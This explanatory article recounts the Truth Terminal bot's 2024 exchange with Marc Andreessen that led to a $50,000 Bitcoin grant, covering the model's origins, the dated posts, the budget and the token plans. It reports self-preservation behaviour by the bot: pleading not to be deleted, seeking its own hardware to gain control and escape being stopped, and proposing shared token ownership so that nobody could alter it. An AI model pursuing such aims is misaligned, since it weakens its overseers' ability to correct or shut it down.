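# Marc Andreessen's 2024 Bitcoin Grant to the Truth Terminal AI Account

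## The account, its maker and its donor before July 2024

In July 2024 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an account on X (formerly Twitter) whose posts were written by a language model. The account had publicly asked for the money. Andreessen gave it as a grant, taking no ownership stake and expecting no repayment. Andy Ayrey, a designer in New Zealand, ran the account. He had trained the model on his own conversations with another AI system, and he read its drafts before they were posted. Three months after the payment, a stranger created a cryptocurrency token based on one of the account's jokes, and the account endorsed it. The July payment then became the start of a widely told story about a machine that raises its own funds. Several versions of that story get the earlier facts wrong, including what kind of model it was and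 when it began to post.

### Andy Ayrey and Infinite Backrooms

Ayrey came to language models as an amateur. The Information, a technology news site, described him as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who experimented with them as a passion project. For an October 2024 Daily Dot article, *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, Ettinger looked at the work on Ayrey's website and found mostly web design and the automation of business operations.

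In March 2024 the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, and Ayrey started talking to it through the company's interface for developers. According to a March 2025 profile in the newsletter Pirate Wires, he wanted his evenings back, so he set two copies of Claude talking to each other without him. He had primed one copy with talk of consciousness and self-awareness, and he prompted the other to imitate a command line, the text screen where a user types instructions to a computer. He changed only the prompts, not the models. The transcripts went onto a website, Infinite Backrooms, which Ayrey announced on X on 19 March, according to *Truth Terminal* (2024), an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet jokes. The collection grew to some 9,000 conversations, and Ayrey estimated that about a third of them drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist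 ideas.

In one conversation, the two copies of Claude began discussing Goatse.cx, a website online from 1999 to 2004 whose front page showed an obscene photograph. People tricked one another into opening it, and its name is still associated with the crude pranks of the early web. The copies wrote a mock scripture, the "Goatse Gospels", that treated the picture as an object of religious contemplation. Ayrey thought the joke could spread. With help from another copy of Claude, he wrote a paper on AI-generated religions in which, Ettinger reports, he argued that such ideas might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". Truth Terminal's later catchphrase, the "Goatse Singularity", combines the website's name with the singularity, the hypothetical moment when technological progress runs beyond human control.

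### How Ayrey made the model

A developer trains a language model by running passages of text through it. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the one that did. After trillions of such steps, the result is a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way. In an example from Pirate Wires, a base model asked for help with homework might reply that it has to get the work done tonight, because that is also a plausible continuation. Companies therefore train their products further until they answer like a polite assistant.

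This further training is called fine-tuning. It repeats the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts and changes the model's writing style and the subjects it returns to. Ayrey fine-tuned a base model on records of his own exchanges with Claude because he wanted a copy of himself that could continue the conversation in his absence. No company had trained this model to behave like an assistant, and Ayrey's records were unlikely to have that effect.

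The copy came out cruder than the original, and Ayrey has given two explanations. *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* (Siwei Guai Guai, 2024), published by the Chinese cryptocurrency outlet BlockBeats on 20 July 2024, reports that he suspected he had fed the model too much of certain material, such as explorations of mental concepts, internet subcultures and Spider Jerusalem, the foul-mouthed journalist from the comic *Transmetropolitan*. Eight months later he told Pirate Wires that a coding mistake had oversampled the moments when Claude refused one of his requests, so that these made up most of the training set. In both explanations, the training set repeated some passages too often. A passage that appears ten times adjusts the weights ten times, so a model trained mostly on provocations will mostly write provocations. The explanations differ on which passages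 were repeated, and Ayrey has not published the data. The second better explains the subject matter, since jokes about Goatse were among the things Claude had declined to write.

The amount of text is uncertain too. Ayrey put it at "maybe 500 megabytes" in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew published by the Collective Intelligence Project. That would be roughly 80 million words, far more than one man types in a few months, so if the figure is right, most of the words were Claude's. Another count in circulation is about 500 conversations, which would come to much less text unless each was as long as a long novel. Even 500 megabytes would be, by rough arithmetic, less than one part in 100,000 of the more than 15 trillion word fragments on which Meta says it trained Llama 3.

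### Which model it was

Sources name three different models behind Truth Terminal. Siwei Guai Guai is the most exact, identifying it as the 70-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3. Some later retellings say Llama 3.1 70B. Know Your Meme calls the account one of Ayrey's Claude bots, and Ettinger describes it as an outlet for the Claude copies in Infinite Backrooms.

Truth Terminal was running on a Llama 3 model, not Llama 3.1, when the account requested money from Andreessen. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. By then the account had been posting for five weeks, and Andreessen's money had arrived almost two weeks earlier. The BlockBeats article also came out three days before Llama 3.1. Ayrey may have rebuilt Truth Terminal on the newer model later, which would explain the discrepancy. Agnew's interview gives "Llama 70b" without a version number,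 which is compatible with Llama 3.

The attribution of the posts to Claude is mistaken. A retrained version of Meta's Llama wrote them, though Claude supplied much of its training text and remained its regular conversation partner. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and can cut off a customer, while anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama's weights and retrain them independently. Ayrey therefore needed neither company's approval to make his model, and neither could shut it down remotely. Siwei Guai Guai reports that in July 2024 the model ran on computers rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Amazon could have stopped it there, but a model with downloadable weights can be moved to another host.

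### The first three weeks on X

Know Your Meme reproduces the account's first post, dated 17 June 2024: "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths." Siwei Guai Guai gives the same date, and Walker (2024), in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, a news item written on 10 July, dates the account's start to mid-June. Pirate Wires places both the idea for the model and the opening of the account in July, but it relies on an interview given long after the event, so the dated post is better evidence.

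A persona account such as Truth Terminal posts to a single public timeline without anyone asking it a question, and presents one continuing character to all its readers. A chatbot such as ChatGPT instead answers each user in a separate, private conversation. Strangers' replies to a persona account can enter the text from which the model produces its next post, so running jokes build up and the character acquires a reputation. In Ayrey's set-up, the model wrote inside a simulated command line, where one of the available commands was to post to X.

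The account's display name was "terminal of truths". Siwei Guai Guai takes it as a reference to TruthGPT, a truth-seeking AI that Elon Musk had promised in 2023, though the command line in Infinite Backrooms is at least as likely a source. Walker saw stream-of-consciousness philosophy in the posts, while Siwei Guai Guai saw nonsense, exaggeration and vulgar jokes. One early post described a dream of being a machine-learning model stuck in a loop while trying to learn the board game Go, and ended with gratitude at being human.

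The account did not mention Goatse at first. According to a post on 5 July, it was switching its main source of information from X to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum with a reputation for offensive humour. It is unknown whether the model could read 4chan at all. Know Your Meme dates the first mention of Goatse to 7 July, in a reply containing the words "goatse_gospels". The theme that later defined the account had been public for about a day when Andreessen first posted about it.

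Ayrey's involvement was publicly visible before mid-July, when Know Your Meme says he revealed himself as the account's creator. He replied in a thread with the account on its first day, and the post that drew Andreessen's comment on 8 July was Ayrey's own, about his model and what it would do with money.

Truth Terminal had few followers until Andreessen's attention made it popular. The Information reports that it had a few dozen before he took an interest. Pirate Wires reports 8,000 in the account's first week online, which cannot be right if that week began on 17 June but fits if it began with Andreessen's first post. A text from Infinite Backrooms, written just after the grant and quoted by Ettinger, mentions 8,500 followers. Truth Terminal's first post had only 40 likes four months later, when the account was famous.

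### Marc Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Andreessen, born in 1971, was by then one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley. As a student at the University of Illinois, he helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993. He then co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought the web to the general public. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which became a large investor in cryptocurrency companies, among other businesses. He had sat since 2008 on the board of Facebook, now Meta, which made Truth Terminal's base model. In 2022 his firm put $400 million into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the platform on which Truth Terminal posted. Nothing suggests that either tie played a part in the grant. An estimate from 2022 put his fortune at about $1.35 billion, some 27,000 times the sum he sent.

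Andreessen had also become one of the most vocal opponents of attempts to slow AI down. In June 2023 he published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that dismissed fears of human extinction as a moral panic and likened the people who held them to a cult. He argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it is superstition to think it will develop motives of its own. The essay gives reason to doubt that his later banter with Truth Terminal, in which he treated the bot as a party to a negotiation, reflected a belief that it had wishes.

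Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. It presents technology, driven by free markets, as the source of nearly all human progress. On AI it goes further than the June essay, arguing that any slowdown will cause deaths that the technology would have prevented, which Andreessen calls a form of murder. It lists existential risk and tech ethics among enemy ideas. Roberts (2023) noted in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Manifesto’ is a 5,000-word rant* that the text never mentions crypto, in which a16z had invested heavily.

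The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints" that includes the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism. This movement, e/acc for short, took shape in 2022 on anonymous Twitter accounts. Its adherents believe that technological progress is the best form of philanthropy, that markets should drive it as fast as they can, and that governments should not regulate it. Some look forward to technology and capital together overturning the existing social order. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a danger to human survival. By 2023, "accelerationist" and "doomer" had become the names for the two sides in online arguments about AI.

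Walker reports that Truth Terminal built its following among e/acc accounts and AI enthusiasts. He wrote this two days after Andreessen's first post, so he may be mixing the early readers with those Andreessen brought in. Either way, the account had an obvious appeal for people who thought AI companies had made their products timid. Its model had no assistant training, told dirty jokes and, as Pirate Wires describes it, pleaded not to be deleted.

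Andreessen was one of these readers. Pirate Wires reports that he was among the account's first few dozen followers, and The Information reports that he followed it "seemingly out of nowhere" before he began to chat with it. Neither publication reports when he followed the account or how he found it.

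## The public exchange of 8 to 10 July 2024, post by post

In a podcast with Ben Horowitz in October 2024, Andreessen said that he came across Truth Terminal in late spring, found it funny and started talking to it. The account opened on 17 June, so this is possible only if he found it within days. He may have been imprecise about dates. In *a16z Talks GOAT*, a condensed transcript for BlockBeats (zhouzhou, 2024), he also gives the account's age as eight or nine months, when it was four. Know Your Meme describes his post of 8 July as their first interaction, and the talks that led to the grant grew out of it.

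### The two wish lists

Ayrey raised the subject on the evening of 8 July, New Zealand time, when he posted about why his model was still "imprisoned" on X. In Siwei Guai Guai's paraphrase, he complained that its head was full of filth and that it could not stay serious for more than three seconds. He had asked the model what it would do with $5 million, and he attached an image of its answer. The model began with sensible plans for shares, property and an AI laboratory devoted to "existential hope", the hopeful counterpart of existential risk. It then proposed a film about the Goatse Singularity and a large party for freaks.

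Ayrey, not the model, suggested the sum of $5 million. The model responded with a list, much as people do when a friend asks what they would do if they won the lottery. The list's shift from property to Goatse is also consistent with a base model that had plenty of sober answers to draw on and that Ayrey's fine-tuning had pushed towards obscene jokes.

Andreessen responded 71 minutes later, at half past midnight in California. He quoted Ayrey's post and wrote "FREE @truth_terminal," without explaining what freedom would mean for a language model. Ayrey's post appeared under his comment, so his readers also saw the wish list.

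The bot replied under his post. It said it was astonished that its joke had led Andreessen to start a liberation movement for it, and then described what it would do with another $5 billion, a thousand times its earlier imaginary budget. It would put $1 billion each into an AI laboratory, a biology laboratory and an investment fund for freaks, and spend the remaining $2 billion on land for reforestation. It also proposed to buy Andreessen. It told another user that he was worth $20 billion, far above outside estimates. These details come from Siwei Guai Guai. Know Your Meme summarises the reply as a repeat of the $5 million plan. The reply may have contained both, since the Chinese account treats the $5 billion as additional money.

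Ayrey then announced that he had prepared a Bitcoin wallet for the bot, to help it with property, AI safety research and the purchase of Andreessen. Nobody had publicly offered money yet. The announcement continued the joke, but it also gave a rich reader a way to send the bot money.

Parts of both lists reappeared after the negotiation. Ettinger quotes an Infinite Backrooms text that the bot wrote soon after the grant. It includes films, forests, an existential hope laboratory and a token launch "to get $5MM", 100 times Andreessen's $50,000 grant.

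### From a purchase to a grant

In a new post, the bot wrote, "marc and I are having a conversation about buying me and releasing me". Andreessen had written nothing in public about buying it, and the only purchase anyone had mentioned in the thread was the reverse, with the bot as the buyer. The bot then refused to be sold. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, an early news report, it asked instead for a "mandate" that its intentions would be respected. Know Your Meme quotes those intentions as "to make fart jokes, write poetry, and contemplate the goatse singularity".

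The bot used "mandate" to mean something closer to a guarantee that whoever controlled the model would let it carry on as before. The word normally means authority to act for someone else. The bot ended the post by praising Andreessen as the ideal benefactor.

Andreessen did not take up the guarantee and replied, "I thought you wanted to buy me." The bot immediately answered that, on reflection, buying him would not be right. It now preferred an arrangement in which he would have "an obligation to release me or someone equally as good as open source".

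According to Siwei Guai Guai, the bot proposed that any attempt to lock it up would automatically turn it into an open-source model, which in AI loosely means one whose weights anyone can download. Nobody could recall the copies, so an owner who disliked its jokes would gain nothing by silencing it, because other people could still run the same model. Andreessen would keep one power, to "freeze" its behaviour whenever he found that useful. In machine learning, freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged, so the bot was probably offering him a say over further training. The bot again ended its post with praise, calling Andreessen kind-hearted and the best person for the task.

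The proposal did not account for Ayrey's control of the model's weights. Andreessen could neither lock them up nor publish them without acquiring the model, which the bot had just ruled out. But the words "or someone equally as good" meant he could have supported the release of a different model. Meta, on whose board he sat, was already publishing models of that kind.

Andreessen did not address the release clause and suggested a "grant instead of an investment", according to International Business Times. He also asked the bot what it needed to fulfil its goals. In the October podcast he said he had first considered a term sheet, a short document setting out the price and conditions of an investment. He dropped the idea because this was a random bot without a coherent business plan. There was also no company to buy shares in. A grant avoided these problems and made the release clause largely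 pointless, because a donor gains no right to lock anything up.

The bot replied by asking for a computer of its own, money to improve the model, a financial reserve and a stipend for Ayrey. It also proposed a crypto token that only people who had engaged with the bot enough could buy, because, it said, only those with a real interest in its growth "would be able to sabotage me later on". According to Moneycessity's *This AI Just CHANGED Investing FOREVER*, a newsletter article that transcribes the posts loosely, the bot added that it would negotiate on every point.

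Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", offered a one-time grant of $50,000 and asked for a Bitcoin address. "Terms" probably refers to the list of needs, because International Business Times and Siwei Guai Guai both place his acceptance after that list, and neither reports any promise about open source.

The bot posted a Bitcoin address. Moneycessity quotes Ayrey confirming that it was genuine and admitting that he had removed the stray word "reflections" from the end. Andreessen then sent 0.86643115 Bitcoin, according to Ettinger. If that was worth exactly $50,000, one Bitcoin cost about $57,700. The fractional amount suggests that he chose the sum in dollars and converted it. He wrote that he looked forward to updates on the project. By 11 July the bot was telling Ayrey that it wanted a yacht. When Ayrey objected that $50,000 would not buy one, it asked whether any cost less. Andreessen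 remarked that there was nothing wrong with wanting a yacht.

### The dates

International Business Times puts the whole conversation on Wednesday, 10 July. Siwei Guai Guai spreads it over three days and dates the payment to 10 July. Walker, writing on the afternoon of 10 July in the eastern United States, reported that Andreessen had given the money "last evening", that is, on 9 July. The cryptocurrency news site Protos also dates the payment to 9 July in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

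X gives every post a number, visible in its web address, that encodes when it was posted. In binary, the last 22 digits identify the machine that issued the number and distinguish posts from the same millisecond. The digits before them count the milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010. Dividing the post number by 2²², or 4,194,304, and discarding the remainder gives this count. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts it to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual reference point for computer clocks.

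Andreessen's post offering $50,000 is number 1810840616835895625. The division gives 431,738,046,845, and the addition gives 1,720,573,021,502 milliseconds, which is 00:57 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 10 July. The same calculation dates four other posts.

| Post | Number | UTC | New York | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot's first mention of Goatse | 1810120487336632525 | 8 July, 01:15 | 7 July, 21:15 | 8 July, 09:15 |
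| Ayrey's post about the $5 million | 1810197013524623821 | 8 July, 06:19 | 8 July, 02:19 | 8 July, 14:19 |
| Andreessen's call to free the bot | 1810214992115048476 | 8 July, 07:31 | 8 July, 03:31 | 8 July, 15:31 |
| The bot's plans for the money | 1810623532432605629 | 9 July, 10:34 | 9 July, 06:34 | 9 July, 18:34 |
| Andreessen's offer of $50,000 | 1810840616835895625 | 10 July, 00:57 | 9 July, 20:57 | 10 July, 08:57 |

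Andreessen made the offer on the evening of 9 July in the United States, when it was already the morning of 10 July in China, so the American and Chinese dates for the grant agree. The International Business Times date for the offer is correct if it uses UTC, but the article places the whole conversation on one day, although it began on Monday, 8 July.

The number shows when Andreessen made the offer, and he paid later. Walker's article, published at 18:16 UTC on 10 July, described the grant as already made, so Andreessen paid within about 17 hours of offering. If Walker's "last evening" is exact, Andreessen paid within about three hours.

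Time zones also explain a disagreement over dates in the middle of the exchange. Siwei Guai Guai dates the bot's first reply to Andreessen to 9 July, but Know Your Meme dates a later post, about "buying me and releasing me", to 8 July. If each outlet used its local calendar, both posts appeared between noon and midnight on 8 July in New York, when it was already 9 July in Beijing. The first reply would then have come at least eight hours after Andreessen's call.

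The post numbers in the table also show that the bot had been posting about the Goatse theme for a little over six hours when Andreessen joined in. The calendar dates alone would suggest a day.

Andreessen made his offer more than 41 hours after his first post, though retellings tend to make the exchange read like a quick chat. The bot posted its plans at 03:34 California time, and he accepted them just before six that evening. He had a full day to think it over, or to ask Ayrey about it in private.

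In the podcast transcript, one speaker recalls messaging Ayrey privately for a few months to find out whether the bot was genuine. zhouzhou attributes the remark to Horowitz, but Andreessen says soon afterwards that Ayrey sent him many of the background conversations, so the speaker was probably Andreessen. The account was three weeks old on 8 July, so most of those months must have followed the grant. If any of the messages came before the grant, the public thread was only part of the conversation.

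### How the request was framed

The posts presented a payment for computing and software as the rescue of a prisoner. Ayrey called the model imprisoned and Andreessen called for its freedom before the bot took up the theme. The bot was already inclined that way. Moneycessity quotes Janus, an AI researcher who helped Ayrey with the training, recalling that the model began asking for "more degrees of freedom" immediately after its creation.

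The meaning of freedom changed from post to post. In the proposed deal it meant publishing the bot's weights, and in the list of needs it meant giving the bot its own computer. These two steps are independent. A model running on its own computer can remain secret, and publishing the weights would not have stopped Ayrey from reviewing what the account posted. Money could buy the computer, but publishing the weights required only Ayrey's decision and compliance with Meta's licence.

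The bot did not always ask for release. Siwei Guai Guai reports that when it discussed with Ayrey whether it should have unlimited computing power and no human supervision, the bot said this would be very dangerous and that complete release was a bad idea for the time being. It argued for caution when Ayrey asked about the risks and requested guarantees against restriction when Andreessen called for it to be freed, so neither answer is good evidence of a settled wish.

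Twice the bot set conditions for Andreessen and finished with a compliment. Writers of fundraising letters often do the same, asking for something and then telling the reader that nobody is better placed to give it. The web text used to train the model would have included many such letters. It is doubtful that the compliments had any effect. Andreessen answered the first by reminding the bot that it had meant to buy him, and the second by changing the form of the deal.

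The sums fell from $5 billion to a five-figure budget. Andreessen never refused the $5 billion, and the bot did not lower its price in response to him. It produced a realistic budget when he asked a realistic question. The exchange therefore only superficially resembles a technique that the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues described in 1975, in which people make an extravagant request, accept the refusal and then ask for the smaller thing they wanted from the start.

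The bot clearly backed down only once, over buying Andreessen, right after he pointed out the contradiction. In most conversations that language models learn from, people respond to such a challenge with an apology or a revised offer. The bot could therefore have conceded without a plan, and other posts suggest it didn't have one. Walker quotes it demanding protection from "tokenisation / commodification" at about the time it was proposing to divide its own ownership into tokens. A negotiator with a strategy would have avoided presenting both positions to the other side.

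Andreessen took most of the steps that led to the grant. He proposed it, asked for the figures, set the amount and requested the address. The bot contributed the talk of a sale, the release clause, the token and the budget items. Before his question, the large sums in its posts were imaginary, and the first of them came from Ayrey. In October, Andreessen said that the model had started announcing in July that it needed money for its many plans. The posts do mention plans, but the direct request for money to run and improve the bot came in answer to his question.

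This sequence counts against Moneycessity's interpretation that the AI manipulated a human into paying it. The bot had some influence on Andreessen, because it entertained him and gave him an occasion to be generous, but he needed little persuading to make this kind of grant. He told Horowitz that they had already been making small research grants to independent hackers who experiment with language models, and that a16z had a programme for such grants.

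## What the money was for and how it was spent

### The budget

When Andreessen asked what it needed, Truth Terminal listed a computer, more training and a financial reserve. International Business Times quotes its description of the computer as "a CPU to call my own". A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor, but large language models mostly run on graphics processors, so the phrase probably referred to a whole machine. Truth Terminal gave no price for the computer, but it gave a range of amounts for the training and another for the reserve.

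| Item | Price | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A computer of its own | None given | To stop relying on rented machines |
| "AI tunings" | $10,000 to $15,000 | To improve the model |
| "Financial security" | $20,000 to $30,000 | For emergencies, and for an allowance to Ayrey |

The priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, so Andreessen's $50,000 left $5,000 to $20,000 for the computer. Even the lower amount would buy a modest machine. He has not explained how he chose the sum.

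Even $5,000 would have bought a computer able to run the model in compressed form. The model has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes and makes the model slightly less accurate. The best consumer graphics cards of 2024 had 24 gigabytes of memory and a list price of about $1,600, so two of them in a good desktop computer would have been enough. The uncompressed model would have needed data-centre cards. Two with 80 gigabytes each could hold it, but the newest sold for $25,000 or more apiece.

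According to Siwei Guai Guai, the bot had been telling Ayrey for some time that it wanted its own hardware so that it could gain control. With its own machine, the model would have been beyond Amazon's power to stop, but Ayrey could still have stopped it because he would have owned the machine and known its passwords. The financial case for the purchase was stronger. In 2024 Amazon charged about $5.70 an hour for a computer with four 24-gigabyte cards, or roughly $4,000 for a month of continuous use. At that rate a $5,000 machine would have paid for itself in five or six weeks, though more slowly if Ayrey ran the model for only a few hours a day.

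The tuning money was meant to make the model more receptive to new concepts and more "game-object-oriented". The second phrase is unclear and may be a mistranslation, since it comes from an English version of a Chinese article about posts written in English.

Computing time would have used little of this money. A standard estimate of the work needed to train a model is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. Ayrey's 500 megabytes, if that figure is right, would be about 125 million fragments. Training on them once would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or about 36 hours on one of the best data-centre GPUs of the time. At a rental price of $4 an hour, each pass through the text would have cost around $150, and $10,000 would have paid for more than 60. Choosing and cleaning the texts takes far more human effort, and Ayrey would have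 had to do most of it, so a large part of the tuning budget would probably have paid for his time.

International Business Times reports that the reserve was for a period when the bot's ability to make money was impaired. The bot had not made any money by July 2024. Siwei Guai Guai includes Ayrey's allowance in the reserve but gives no figure for it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $50,000 was for him. The budget did not include the films, forests and laboratories from the bot's earlier wish lists.

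### The token the bot proposed

The bot also told Andreessen that it planned to launch a crypto token. A blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records who holds how many units of a token. The issuer can attach rights to the units, such as votes on how to run a project. Truth Terminal wanted to use tokens to divide up its own ownership so that no single party could control it. Siwei Guai Guai reports that the bot recommended this to Andreessen as a way to "freeze" its current behaviour. If ownership was spread widely enough, nobody could change the bot alone.

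Ayrey could have restricted sales to people who had talked to the bot by keeping a record of them, matching them to wallet addresses, and programming the sale to reject every other address.

The restriction would have been easy to get around. One person can open many accounts on X and chat with the bot from each. And if the first buyers were free to resell, a rich outsider could later buy a majority of the tokens without ever chatting with the bot. A ban on resale would have prevented this, but it would also have put off buyers hoping for a profit, and the bot would have raised less money.

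The plan also lacked a legal link between the tokens and the bot. Buyers would have owned only the tokens, while Ayrey kept the account and the model's weights. To give the holders real control, he would have had to transfer both to a company or foundation whose rules required it to follow their votes. None of the July reports mentions such a transfer.

A token of this kind would have carried some legal risk in the United States, where a share in a venture that other people run can count as a security, and selling securities to the public generally requires registration. In the October podcast, as zhouzhou transcribes it, Horowitz complained that the Securities and Exchange Commission went after tokens with a practical use and left memecoins alone. His firm invests in crypto and was in a political fight with the commission, so he was not neutral. If he was right, the bot's restricted token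 would have been more likely than a memecoin to get Ayrey into legal trouble.

Planning continued after the grant, and the bot announced that it would soon issue a token. On 12 July it said that it did not want the price to soar and then collapse to zero once people recognised a "pump and dump", a fraud in which promoters talk up something they own, sell it to newcomers and leave them with the loss. Ayrey suggested two tokens, $GOATC to represent the indulgence of desires and another to represent the bot's environmental conscience. The bot liked the idea but preferred to combine the two qualities, which suggested a single token. Ayrey was considering two blockchains for it, Solana and Base.

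According to Siwei Guai Guai, other people had put counterfeit tokens on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token in a few clicks, by 20 July. In an angry response, the bot told those who wanted quick money to go to the impostors, and those who wanted what it called ecosexual ideas about the AI singularity to come to it.

According to Pirate Wires, Truth Terminal responded to Andreessen's offer of $50,000 by saying that it was "OK with making money" only if this served its core goals, which were fart jokes, poetry and the Goatse Singularity. Siwei Guai Guai instead places a similar statement in the token proposal, before the payment.

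### Whether the grant caused the token plan

Andreessen's firm, a16z, later reversed the order of events. In a page posted on its website on 22 October 2024 to present the podcast, it wrote that the grant "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token". The episode notes for The Ben & Marc Show's *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* contain the same sentence, but according to the short summary above them, the funding inspired an anonymous developer to create GOAT.

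The July reports contradict the claim about the bot's ambition. International Business Times and Siwei Guai Guai both say the token was among the plans the bot set out in reply to Andreessen's suggestion of a grant, before he sent the $50,000. Andreessen's recollection in the podcast is closer to his firm's version. He said the bot began to discuss a memecoin after it received the grant, and at one point wanted to issue NFTs, which are tokens that each stand for a single item, usually a picture. The NFT idea may well have come after the grant. On the token, the July reports deserve more weight because their writers had the posts in front of them, while Andreessen was speaking three months later.

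Walker makes the opposite error in the headline of his 10 July report, where he writes that Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 "To Launch A Goatse Memecoin". The headline confirms that the token was already being discussed, but the bot's budget included nothing for a launch, and Andreessen did not name the token as his reason for paying.

The grant may still have encouraged the plan. Within three days of the offer, Ayrey and the bot were discussing names and blockchains, which the earlier proposal had left open. The payment also made the account better known to strangers who might create tokens about it. The Information reports that someone created GOAT as Andreessen's posts were drawing attention to the bot. Pirate Wires makes a more modest claim than a16z, that the grant and the bot's obsession with Goatse together "indirectly sparked a memecoin frenzy". That is plausible, but the effect of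 the money is hard to separate from that of Andreessen's posts, which would have reached the same followers if he had sent nothing.

Truth Terminal never issued the token it had described. Andreessen said in the podcast that the bot had no tool for creating tokens or NFTs, only a Bitcoin wallet. Someone else created GOAT, and Protos reports that Ayrey acknowledged that neither he nor the bot had made it. GOAT had none of the safeguards from July. Anyone could buy it, even if they had never talked to the bot, and it gave buyers no share in the bot's ownership.

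### Andreessen's reasons

Andreessen gave the fullest explanation of why he paid in the October podcast. He found the bot's posts funny and relaxing. He contrasted them with the products of the large AI companies, which he thought scolded users for the slightest deviation, like a mix of an irritating schoolteacher and a bad personnel manager. He said a group of independent hackers wanted to build more amusing models and learn how such models work inside. They reminded him of the early internet and the first experiments with cars and telephones, and he thought clever people working on odd projects had often made breakthroughs.

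Andreessen called the payment a research grant for the bot's experiments and grouped it with the small grants that he and a16z were already giving to hackers like Ayrey. In August 2023, the firm had opened a programme that funded developers of open-source AI without taking a stake in their work. Ayrey would have been a natural candidate, as an independent developer who had retrained a model with downloadable weights. Andreessen did not say whether he had paid Ayrey through this programme, and applying through a joking public thread would be unusual.

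Part of this explanation may be hindsight, since the grant was famous by October and "research" sounds more dignified than "joke". But Andreessen had publicly proposed a grant instead of an investment in July, when nobody had reason to expect that the bot would become connected with a valuable token. He also conceded in the podcast that the bot had no coherent business plan, which he would have had little reason to say if he wanted to look far-sighted.

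Given Andreessen's complaints about commercial chatbots, the grant can also be read as a political gesture in favour of AI without restrictions. On the podcast, the AI safety movement is blamed for a frenzy of speech suppression, and "FREE @truth_terminal" fits that complaint. But the grant removed no restrictions in practice, because the model had never had a company's safety training and Ayrey could still review its posts. Andreessen's politics help explain why he enjoyed this bot more than others, but he did not cite them as his reason for sending money.

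Protos considers the exchange tongue-in-cheek. It argues that Andreessen knew he was donating to Ayrey and that both men played up a good storyline for social media. Andreessen said in the podcast that the payment was effectively the same as sending money to Ayrey, though he added that he had negotiated with the bot. The Information also describes the gift as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. Protos is wrong only in calling the payment a venture capitalist's investment in a human, because Andreessen acquired nothing that could produce a return.

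Know Your Meme gives a more joking account, saying the grant was meant to bring the bot closer to its "$5 million plan" and further its study of Goatse. But Andreessen had accepted a different and much smaller budget. The entry is useful mainly for showing that readers at the time did not expect a serious explanation.

The payment could be both a joke and a research grant, since Andreessen could enjoy pretending to bargain with a machine and also think its creator deserved some money. Given his fortune, he didn't need a stronger reason to give $50,000.

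### What a grant meant in practice

Investors in young crypto projects often ask for shares in the company and a right to some of the tokens it may issue later. Ayrey had no company to sell shares in, but the bot had just announced a token, and Andreessen could have asked for a portion of it but did not. In the podcast, both he and Horowitz stressed that they owned no part of GOAT and that a16z had no connection with it.

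A right to the bot's future tokens would probably not have given Andreessen any GOAT, because it would have covered tokens issued by Ayrey or the bot, and a stranger created GOAT. Because the money was a grant rather than an investment, Andreessen could discuss the token's rise on his firm's podcast without promoting something he owned.

Andreessen probably paid with his own money. In zhouzhou's transcript he says "I provided", and according to the a16z page, he decided on the grant himself. The transcript's headline, which includes the phrase "the AI We Funded", suggests that the firm paid, but an editor wrote it for a condensed text. A venture fund would also have been an odd source, since its money belongs largely to outside investors who expect returns. The firm could have paid from its own budget, as it does with its research grants. The public record of the Bitcoin transfer cannot settle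 the matter, because a blockchain shows addresses but not their owners' names.

Andreessen called the grant unconditional in the podcast, and no one has reported any conditions. He had described the bot's terms as "acceptable", but these were a wish list, and he did not ask for a promise that the money would be spent on it. He said he looked forward to updates on the project, but Ayrey did not owe him the spending report that a research foundation normally asks for. If Ayrey sent one, neither of them has published it.

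### Where the money went

The day after Andreessen's offer, Walker reported that the bot still planned to pay for computing and upgrades, but now also wanted to "set up a Discord server, pay some humans to help me out". Discord hosts group chats, so a server would have given the bot's followers a place to gather. Several accounts that appeared to belong to humans replied to ask the bot for work.

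When Know Your Meme questioned the bot directly for the same report, it said it would use the money to make Ayrey sing silly songs about Goatse and then run a campaign to get him elected prime minister of New Zealand. It rated the chances of this at more than 50 per cent. It expressed its wish for a yacht on 11 July. The bot's spending plan changed with the setting, as it gave a budget to an investor who asked what it needed and a joke to a website about internet jokes. The July posts show what the bot wrote about money, but they are poor evidence of what Ayrey was likely to do with it.

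Only one expense is on record. Andreessen said in the podcast that the bot started negotiating with Ayrey immediately after the grant, because it was frustrated that it could write jokes but not make pictures. It paid Ayrey $1,000 to connect it to an image generator. A language model produces only text, so the bot would write a description of a picture. Ayrey's software would send the description to a model like DALL-E or Stable Diffusion, which turns descriptions into images, and pass the result back for posting. According to Andreessen, the bot wanted the pictures partly to sell them as NFTs.

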